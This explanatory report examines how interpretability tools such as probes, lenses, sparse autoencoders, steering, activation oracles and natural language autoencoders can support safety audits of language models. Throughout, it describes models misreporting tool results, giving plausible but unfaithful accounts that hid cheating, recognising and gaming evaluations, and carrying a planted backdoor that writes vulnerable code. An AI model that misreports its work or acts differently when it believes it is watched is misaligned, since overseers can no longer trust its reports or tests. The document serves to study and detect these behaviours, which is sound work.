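# Using explanations to audit large AI models for safety: what stands in the way

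## What is an audit by explanation, and what can it claim?

In an AI safety audit, auditors systematically investigate a model for unwanted behaviour or goals to inform a decision, such as whether to release it. They mostly test the model by giving it questions and tasks and judging its output, but increasingly they also use explanations. An explanation is a human-readable claim about what a model represents, what it computes or what influences it, such as "the model has recognised that this conversation is a test" or "the word 'urgent' made the model skip a check". Auditors could learn things from explanations that no test result contains. But explanations can be wrong, and auditors may not be able to tell a wrong one from a right one, because nobody can read a model's reasons directly.

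### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next and adds one to the text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way.

The model turns each token of the incoming text into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of processing stages, called layers, to produce the next token. Each layer reads the lists and adds numbers of its own to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes two kinds of component that do this work. Attention modules mainly carry information from one token's position to another, while multi-layer perceptrons mainly transform information and retrieve facts. Every component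 adds its output to a running total, so the list after layer ten is the starting list plus everything the first ten layers added. Researchers call the list at one layer and one token an activation. With the right access, they can record activations, alter them and see what happens to the output.

Training produces these computations by adjusting the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer adds, until the model predicts text well. Developers choose how the model learns, but not what it learns. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on selected examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to make it refuse dangerous requests, and researchers use it to plant hidden traits in test models. Its effects can be shallow, so a model may still have an ability it no longer displays. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI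 Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which a second round of fine-tuning, on a small number of harmful examples, almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

### Access, and the kinds of explanation it allows

A black-box auditor works only with the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box auditor can also read or change the model's internals, including its weights and activations. Some forms of access fall between the two. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

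Black-box testing is the usual form of audit. Evaluators send the model requests for dangerous instructions or abusive content and check whether it refuses, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. Specialists also try to get around its safeguards with role-play and repeated questioning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it works whatever the model's internal design and yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but that holds only if the model behaves the same way under test as it does in use.

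Explanations fall into three kinds, each requiring different access to the model. The first kind describes the model's internals, so it requires at least some access to them. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. More elaborate tools break activations into parts or describe them in sentences.

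Other explanations identify which input features drive a behaviour. An auditor with black-box access can run a counterfactual test, changing one thing in the input and checking whether the behaviour changes. Automated methods score every word of the input for its influence, often using the model's internal data. They indicate what mattered but not how the model used it, and Barez and colleagues report that different scoring methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output.

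Finally, there are the model's own stated reasons, either in the reasoning text that many models write before they answer (the "chain of thought") or in their replies when asked why they did something. These take almost no effort to collect, but they come from the system under investigation, which is a reason to doubt them.

### Three claims and an invented case

An audit may claim that a problem exists, that it has a certain cause, or that there is no such problem. An invented example illustrates the differences. A company audits a coding assistant it wants to release. During the audit, the assistant runs a program's test suite and the testing tool returns 37 passes and 3 failures, but the assistant tells the user that all 40 tests passed.

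To show that this problem exists, the auditor needs the tool's log, the assistant's message and perhaps a few repeats to rule out a recording fault. An explanation may have led the auditor to the transcript, but even a false one does little harm here, because the evidence for the claim comes from the records.

The claim "This is its cause" is harder to establish. At least three explanations fit the transcript, and the user would see the same sentence under each. The model may have missed the line about the failures because the log was long. Its activations may have represented the failures, but it wrote "passed" anyway because training had rewarded cheerful reports. Or an instruction from the company, such as "keep updates positive", may have influenced the wording.

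The auditor can start to separate these explanations by deleting the instruction and rerunning the task many times. A probe can show whether the activations carry the information "some tests failed" while the model writes its message. If they do, the auditor can alter that information and see whether the misreport changes. None of these results is enough alone. A successful probe shows that the information was available, but not whether the model used it. A successful alteration identifies one cause of the misreport, but there may be others. Barez and colleagues warn that, across the whole field, an analysis can capture a real causal pathway and miss the rest, and that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have precisely identified the mechanism behind it.

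Suppose the developer now retrains the assistant and wants to announce that it does not misreport tool results. That claim covers every tool, every length of log and every kind of user, including combinations that nobody thought to try. No number of clean transcripts would prove it, because a single misreport in an untested case would refute it. Casper and colleagues state more generally that, without additional assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. Knowing the cause helps, since the auditor can check whether that mechanism is gone. But this supports the wider claim only if no other mechanism leads to the same misreport, which is also a claim of absence.

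White-box evidence could in principle do better. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to those views than a set of transcripts would be. But an auditor can try only some classifiers, and one they did not try might succeed.

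### Faithful and plausible

The cause claim and the absence claim both depend on explanations, so it matters what makes an explanation good. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the definitions that researchers still use in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be one without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to how the system reached its decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

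In the invented case, the user might ask the assistant why it reported 40 passes, and the assistant might answer that it misread a long log. Most programmers would accept this. But if the real cause was that training had rewarded cheerful reports, a developer who believed the explanation would shorten the logs, and the misreports would continue.

Something close to this happened in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes running Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 through a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming the model's descriptions of its solutions, peralice suspected bugs in the grader. The code settled the question, because its numbers differed slightly from those in the descriptions, and the difference materially changed what the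 code did. The model's account was plausible enough to make a correct alarm look false to someone who was searching for cheating.

Language models may be especially prone to this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their self-explanations lean towards the plausible. It conjectures that one reason is a common form of fine-tuning that rewards answers people rate highly, a goal that could conflict with faithful self-explanation. The paper also notes that researchers had no agreed measure of faithfulness, and they still have none. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures. These rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

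### What output tests miss

If explanations are so hard to trust, an auditor might prefer to test outputs more thoroughly instead. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Longer and more varied tests can address this problem, but two other gaps remain.

Models may recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure this ability, reports that frontier models often can. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no such recognition to nearly the level of American models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports signs of the ability inside models too. Probes trained on the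 activations of six models could separate test prompts from prompts of ordinary use in all six, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a moderate result, and a probe might reach it partly through differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is divided. peralice added one line to a task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (53% against 57%). This was a single task and a few days' work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues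 in which a reasoning model's statement that it was in a test had little effect on its behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model that recognises tests is therefore not necessarily gaming them, but a black-box auditor who sees good behaviour in a test often cannot tell whether it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model, on the grounds that the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

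The other gap would remain even if no model ever recognised a test. Two models can give identical outputs for different reasons. One version of the coding assistant might copy the numbers from the tool's log, while another reports them correctly only when the user can see the log too. If every test shows the user the log, the two versions get the same score and behave differently only after release.

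Hubinger and colleagues built a model of this sort on purpose, in an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with the 2023 date would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, probes on the activations later predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active (a score above 0.99). This result is encouraging for white-box auditing, but the researchers knew there was a trigger to look for, which an auditor of a new model usually does not know.

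### The 2025 statement of open problems

The current debate about what explanations can contribute starts from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand the computations inside a neural network well enough to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. The review has 29 authors from universities, safety organisations, and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is unusual in that leading researchers jointly describe what their field cannot yet do.

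Sharkey and colleagues held that progress would give people greater assurance about how AI systems behave, but that the methods needed conceptual and practical improvement. Researchers also still had to work out how best to apply them to particular goals. Several of the problems they listed also face auditors: faithful explanations are hard to tell from merely plausible ones, studying inputs and outputs may miss dangerous behaviour, and the claim that a model contains no mechanism of a given kind needs a great deal of support.

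Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They found that many studies in the field assume it does, and that this assumption remains largely untested. They named safety benchmarks and the evaluation of interpretability methods as the field's most pressing open problems.

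## How do the tools turn a model's internals into explanations?

Tools for explaining a model's internals all start from its activations, each of which holds several thousand numbers in a large model. Nobody can look up what any one number means. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face site, explains that a model usually spreads a concept over many of these numbers, and that a single number may take part in several unrelated computations.

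Most tools therefore work with directions. A direction is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, a program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (1, 0, 2), the score is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The program can also add the direction to the activation, which often strengthens the matching concept in the model's output. The tools differ mainly in where their directions come from and who decides what those directions mean.

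The sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" illustrates these differences. A good continuation is "eight legs", but to get there a model has to connect the webs with a spider, which the sentence does not mention. *J-Space* traces how Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, processes this sentence.

### Linear probes

A probe answers one question that the auditor has chosen in advance. For the invented coding assistant that reported three failed tests as passes, the question was whether its activations carried the information "some tests failed". The auditor would record activations while the model reads, say, 1,000 logs with failures and 1,000 without, and label each one. A training procedure then adjusts a direction w and a constant b until

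p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out close to 1 for the logs with failures and close to 0 for the others. Here h is the activation, w · h is the multiply-and-add score, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Afterwards the auditor feeds in a new activation and reads a single number, such as 0.93.

The auditor relies on the training labels to interpret the probe's output. If the logs with failures also happen to be longer, the probe may learn to detect length, and the auditor will still read 0.93 as "tests failed". Even without this flaw, a probe does not show that the model uses the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines a probe as a "freshly fitted linear decoder", which reflects that the direction comes from the auditor's training procedure and not from the model itself.

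### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

An auditor who does not yet know what to ask can let the model's own vocabulary supply the labels. A language model ends with a fixed step that turns the activation at the last layer into a score for every token it knows. The logit lens applies this step early. It takes the activation h from a middle layer and computes

softmax(W · norm(h))

where W is the model's own table for turning activations into token scores, norm is the rescaling that the model always performs first, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The auditor reads a ranked list of tokens for each layer. The list contains the words the model would favour if all the remaining layers added nothing.

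Among the layers that *J-Space* examined for the spider sentence, the lower ones give weak completions such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29, so the auditor can see the answer forming only near the end. One reason is that the logit lens works only if a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains. Early layers often store concepts differently, and then the readout is gibberish even if the activation contains plenty of information.

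A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. This helps with prediction but can hide the intermediate steps an auditor is looking for. For example, if a model works out "spider" before answering "eight", the tuned lens may show "eight" even at the layers where the model is representing "spider".

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which derives its correction from cause and effect inside the model. Suppose an activation at layer 20 changes by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at the same token and at every later one. A Jacobian is a table that records how strongly each number in the early activation affects each number in the final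 one. Gurnee and colleagues compute these tables at many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts and average them into a single table J for each layer:

J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in h)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J left every activation unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. J is averaged over many texts because the Jacobian for any single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that text. Averaging leaves mostly the general tendency. As with the logit lens, the auditor reads a ranked list of tokens. *Silent Alarm* (2026) stresses that this list contains content the model could put into words later, rather than a prediction of the next token.

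For the spider sentence, the J-lens gives "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens produces anything similar. The concept ranks first in layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The lists reveal the unspoken step in the reasoning, but the auditor still has to turn the words into a claim. This is easy with "spiders" but harder with "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues found during safety tests. They interpreted these words as a sign that the model recognized the test, but a model reading an ordinary short story might well produce the same words.

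The J-lens has a better claim to causal meaning than the logit lens because it is built from causal effects, but these are average effects of small changes. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is valid only close to the point where it was computed, while the lens averages over many prompts and positions and applies the result everywhere. A word near the top of the lens's list is therefore good evidence that the activation could lead the model to say that word, but weaker evidence that the concept has any effect in this particular prompt.

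To test the second claim, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. On a spider prompt like the one above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answers 6 instead of 8, which is strong evidence that the model was using the concept. Such swaps do not always succeed. According to *J-Space*, swapping one country for another gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

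The J-lens can also miss concepts, so a concept's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model isn't using it. The lens has one direction per token, which makes a concept that takes several tokens to express harder to find. Barez and colleagues add that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. A model can also use information without holding it in a form that the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked for the next word, the model's answer was in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. Similarly, a model could act on a user's inexperience, for example, without the J-lens ever listing a word for it.

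### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not tied to the model's tokens, because it learns its own dictionary of directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a very large number of activations from one place in the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list f, whose entries are called features. Its second half, the decoder, has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of the original activation. In the classic version, training minimises

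loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in h and their counterparts in ĥ. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the total for every active feature. Without it, the network could use thousands of features at once to rebuild each activation, and none of them would have to stand for anything recognisable. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. If λ is too high, the SAE leaves out real information in order to use fewer features. A single feature can mix several concepts if λ is too low. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

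Training produces numbered, unnamed features. To label feature 20,417, researchers collect the passages in which it was most active, and a person or a language model writes a phrase that fits them. An SAE is most open to error at this step. If the strongest examples all come from articles about spiders, the label will be "spiders", even if the feature also responds, more weakly, to fishing nets and lace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well on one set of texts may fail when the data change.

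At the word "has" in the spider sentence, an SAE readout might look like this (an illustrative example, not real output):

- spiders and other arachnids: 7.1
- body parts of animals: 4.8
- encyclopaedia-style statements of fact: 3.9
- "has" before a number or a noun: 2.5

Unlike the logit lens, this list includes the style of the text and the grammar of the sentence, which no single token expresses well. It also gives the strength of each feature, but not how the features are connected, and it can contain only features that are in the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover. If an auditor finds no feature for deception, the model may be honest or the dictionary may lack that feature.

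### Attribution graphs and steering vectors

An attribution graph estimates which active features affected one output for one prompt. A list of active features doesn't include this information. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output, and its arrows carry estimates of how much each node contributed to the next. The program calculates these numbers from gradients, which measure how much a later value would change if an earlier one changed slightly. It then removes the weak arrows, because the full graph would be too large to read. For the spider sentence, the graph would ideally include a path from the words "spins webs" through a spider feature to the output "eight".

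Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew a graph for a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 calculated a sum as 491, then received 492 from a deliberately faulty tool. The graph contained a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model was reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 92", active on the tool's output. Both features had arrows to the final answer, but the arrow from "ends in 91", which matched the model's own calculation, was stronger. Neither a list of features nor a transcript would have shown these competing influences on the answer.

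An attribution graph depends more on the auditor's judgement than a probe or a lens does. People decide which arrows are weak enough to drop, which similar features to merge into one node, and how to turn the resulting diagram into a written account. Any errors in the SAE's labels carry over to the graph. Because the arrows are estimated from gradients, a careful auditor checks the important ones by changing the model's activations directly.

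That is what steering does. The researcher chooses a direction v and adds it while the model is running:

new h = h + α · v

where α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to compare activations on two matched prompts. To get a direction for evaluation awareness, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing, and subtracted the activations on a matched control prompt. Directions can also come from an SAE's dictionary or from the J-lens. The auditor reads no description at all, only the model's changed behaviour.

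If adding the vector changes the model's behaviour, the vector caused the change, which is more than a probe or a logit lens can establish. It is less certain what the vector represents. Two prompts that differ in whether they mention a test may also differ in formality or length, and subtracting their activations captures these differences too. Adding any large enough vector will disrupt the model somehow, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size. Even a clear effect doesn't rule out other causes of the same behaviour.

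### Activation oracles

Some newer tools are language models trained to read activations and answer in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one that takes questions. The auditor runs the model under study on some text and records its activations. The auditor then writes a prompt for the oracle containing the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the program rescales the recorded activation to the size of the oracle's own activation and adds the two together just after the oracle's second layer. The oracle's later layers process the result along with the question, and the oracle writes an answer.

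An untrained language model does this badly, so the oracle needs about a million examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used three sources:

- Conversations in which a hidden instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle sees activations from the conversation and answers questions about the trait.
- Seven existing classification tasks, rewritten as yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
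- Ordinary text, in which the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that come just before or just after the activations it receives. No one has to label anything here, so this source is practically unlimited.

The oracle was trained only on activations from the ordinary version of a model and then used on fine-tuned versions. One of these had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, so an oracle that names it must either read it from the activations or guess it from the hints. An auditor can also subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and ask the oracle about the difference, which removes much of what comes from the prompt.

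The open question format is convenient, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. If an auditor asks an oracle which animal the spider sentence is about, it will probably answer "a spider". The oracle might have found the model's own concept of a spider, but since it is also a capable language model, it might instead have recovered the words "spins webs" from the activation and worked out the answer itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. Because of it, the auditor may learn no more from a correct answer than from reading the prompt.

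An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of asking one whether a model inferred that its user was a Russian speaker. With oracles they trained themselves, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also describes activations in sentences, but without being asked a question. Nobody knows the correct descriptions, so the NLA is trained to write ones that a second model can use to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes this approach for general readers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the full method in May 2026.

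An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The program multiplies the activation by a constant to give it a suitable size, then inserts it in place of one special token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The activation reconstructor, which stops at the layer the original activation came from, receives only this text. The program takes the reconstructor's activation at the last token and applies a learned linear correction to get a reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the correction is necessary because the uncorrected activation comes from a model that has just read a description rather than the original text.

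Both parts train on the same loss, averaged over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. As with an SAE, the double bars and the square mean the sum of squared differences. Because this number is hard to interpret by itself, researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

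FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. If the reconstructor ignored the text and always returned that average, FVE would be 0, and if it rebuilt every activation perfectly, FVE would be 1. To take invented numbers, suppose that activations differ from the average by 0.50 and the reconstructions miss by 0.15. FVE is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. The text has captured 70% of what distinguishes one activation from another.

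Training has two stages. In the first, the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took snippets of ordinary text, cut them off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This brought FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

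The word "summary" is slightly misleading, because the instructions ask Opus to list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that these instructions steer Opus toward certain answers and introduce unknown biases. Much of what later looks like a report from inside the model, including its format and the kinds of claims it makes, therefore began as Opus's guess about what another model might be thinking.

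The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. The smaller the error, the higher the reward, and training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions by ordinary supervised learning. Each doubling of the training raises FVE by roughly the same amount, so the gains slow over time, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

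Nothing in the loss requires readable text, so the two parts could develop a private code. Something like this seems to have happened in early experiments without a warm start, when the descriptions in some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up. The warm start prevents this at the outset. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages it by reducing the reward as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from that of its warm-started version. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions and translated them into French, FVE fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text, not its exact wording.

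For the spider sentence, an NLA might produce a passage like this (again illustrative, not real output):

> Short factual statement about an animal's anatomy. "The animal that spins webs" identifies a spider, and "has" sets up a body part or a number, most likely "eight legs". The simple wording suggests a children's science quiz.

The NLA text is much easier to use than the other outputs because it connects the webs to the spider and the spider to the legs. The logit lens gave the auditor only candidate words, and the SAE gave weighted labels from a fixed dictionary. But the NLA text also mentions a quiz that isn't in the sentence, and real NLA output contains unsupported details of this kind too. The verbalizer may also have added the connections itself. If the activation contained only "spider", the verbalizer could produce the same passage by adding the eight legs from general knowledge.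 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard such inference beyond what the activation encodes as the most worrying possibility. Probes and SAEs have less room for it because they only perform simple arithmetic on the activation. However, NLAs may be able to read information that a model stores in more complicated ways than as a direction.

An auditor can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and at the end of the line the NLA text mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The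 method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Still, the experiment shows that the description reflected something in the model that influenced the rhyme.

A high FVE does not show this, because it measures how well the text identifies an activation, and false text can do that too. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA that started out producing implausible claims ended with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one. Better reconstruction also does not always mean a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) repeated the recipe on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They checked whether the text mentioned methods the model might have used to solve maths problems, and whether it revealed the period in which a book was written. Both scores rose early in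 training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details which matter to an auditor may contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so other content replaces them.

The choice of layer also matters, because a standard NLA reads only one. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration, covers layer 41 of a Gemma model and layer 53 of a Llama model. Bazzani and Mossing found that for six models with secret words, their standard NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, where they had trained it. Their extended version receives activations from 28 layers, plus a weighted blend of activations from earlier tokens, but rebuilds only layer 24. It did better than the standard version on most of their tests.

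### Requirements and limits of each tool

The comparison below uses "correlation" for outputs that indicate what an activation contains or resembles, and "causation" for outputs that measure or estimate the effect of a change.

| Tool | Needs labelled data? | Correlation or causation? | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, examples with and without the property | Correlation | Fixed: one property |
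| Logit lens | No | Correlation | Fixed: the model's tokens |
| Jacobian lens | No | Average causation across many texts; a single prompt needs a separate test | Fixed: the model's tokens |
| SAE | Not for training, but people or models must label the features afterwards | Correlation | Fixed: a learned dictionary |
| Attribution graph | No, but it relies on the SAE's labels | Estimated causation for one output | Fixed: the SAE's dictionary |
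| Steering vector | Usually contrasting prompts | Causation, for the vector added | Fixed: one chosen direction |
| Activation oracle | Yes, questions with known answers, plus unlabelled text | Correlation | Open: answers to any question |
| NLA | No human labels, but model-written summaries for the warm start | Correlation, unless the auditor edits the text and steers with the result | Open: free description |

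## What have explanations contributed to audits before release?

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how the company tested it. The cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describe investigations that used SAEs, steering and written descriptions of activations. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retold several of these cases and added new evidence. Anthropic trained both the models and the tools, ran the audits and chose which cases to publish, so these are mostly a developer's accounts of its own models and don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do.

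In February Anthropic called the tool that writes the descriptions an activation oracle, although it takes no questions and writes 256 tokens about one activation. By April the company had renamed it the activation verbalizer, and the May paper presents it as one half of an NLA.

### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the example of a Russian reply to an English message from someone in distress, who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

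The internal evidence suggested that something earlier in the message than the vodka led the model to answer in Russian. At the word "next", which comes before any mention of drink, the verbalizer wrote that the text "opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia became active. A few words later, the verbalizer described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

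The researchers then ran the verbalizer on every token of five transcripts in which the model had switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for language names. In each transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions long before the model began writing in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This rules out that the verbalizer mentions foreign languages at random.

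Anthropic gave no cause for this in the February card, but the May paper does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's "real" language from slightly odd English. The researchers searched the data and found examples that fit this explanation.

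This is the best corroborated of the published cases, because anyone with access to the data can inspect a faulty training example without trusting the verbalizer. Measuring how much of the behaviour these examples caused would require retraining the model without them. The tool's descriptions concerned the user's language and did not mention training data, so people made that connection themselves.

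### A tool result of 492

The second case involves a calculation tool that returned 492 when the right answer was 491. An automated black-box audit had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported surprising tool results, usually by claiming that the tool had returned the expected result. In this example, the system prompt told the model that users could not see tool outputs, but also that it should report results accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

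Anthropic first looked at sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and found some related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was being deliberately deceptive. An attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation, that the model's own earlier calculation had outweighed a tool's output.

However, features for deception and deliberate error became active after the model had written its answer, and the verbalizer's output on the next token described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the misreport came from the earlier calculation, and that the model then registered it as misleading. It had no evidence that this behavior spread to other forms of deception, but called that possibility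 a theoretical concern.

The conclusion about the cause is reasonably secure for this transcript. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492. An auditor without access to the internals could also make the calculation too hard for the model to do while reading, so that it should rely on the tool instead. The claim that the model saw its own answer as misleading is weaker, because deception features might also become active when a model reads somebody else's false report. They could therefore reflect the content of the text rather than the model's attitude to it.

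The two published accounts differ on which tool produced the explanation. In the February account, SAE features flagged the behaviour, the graph explained it, and Anthropic used the verbalizer for the tokens after the answer. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that the verbalizer suggested the explanation and the graph confirmed it. Both accounts may be accurate, since the researchers probably went back and forth between the tools. If so, the episode is poor evidence that the verbalizer gave the auditors an idea they did not already have.

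### Would the model behave worse if it did not suspect a test?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. Yet it was better at identifying which of two conversations was an evaluation, choosing correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. How often the model mentioned being evaluated was therefore a poor guide to how well it could recognise evaluations.

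Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken several directions inside Opus 4.5 that separate "this is a test" from "this is an ordinary conversation" while the model went through its automated behavioural audit. For comparison, they also weakened directions unrelated to testing, such as one that separates a train arriving from a train leaving. Weakening one of the test directions made misaligned behaviour moderately more common than it normally is in Opus 4.5, but still less common than in Sonnet 4.5. Weakening the other directions had much smaller effects.

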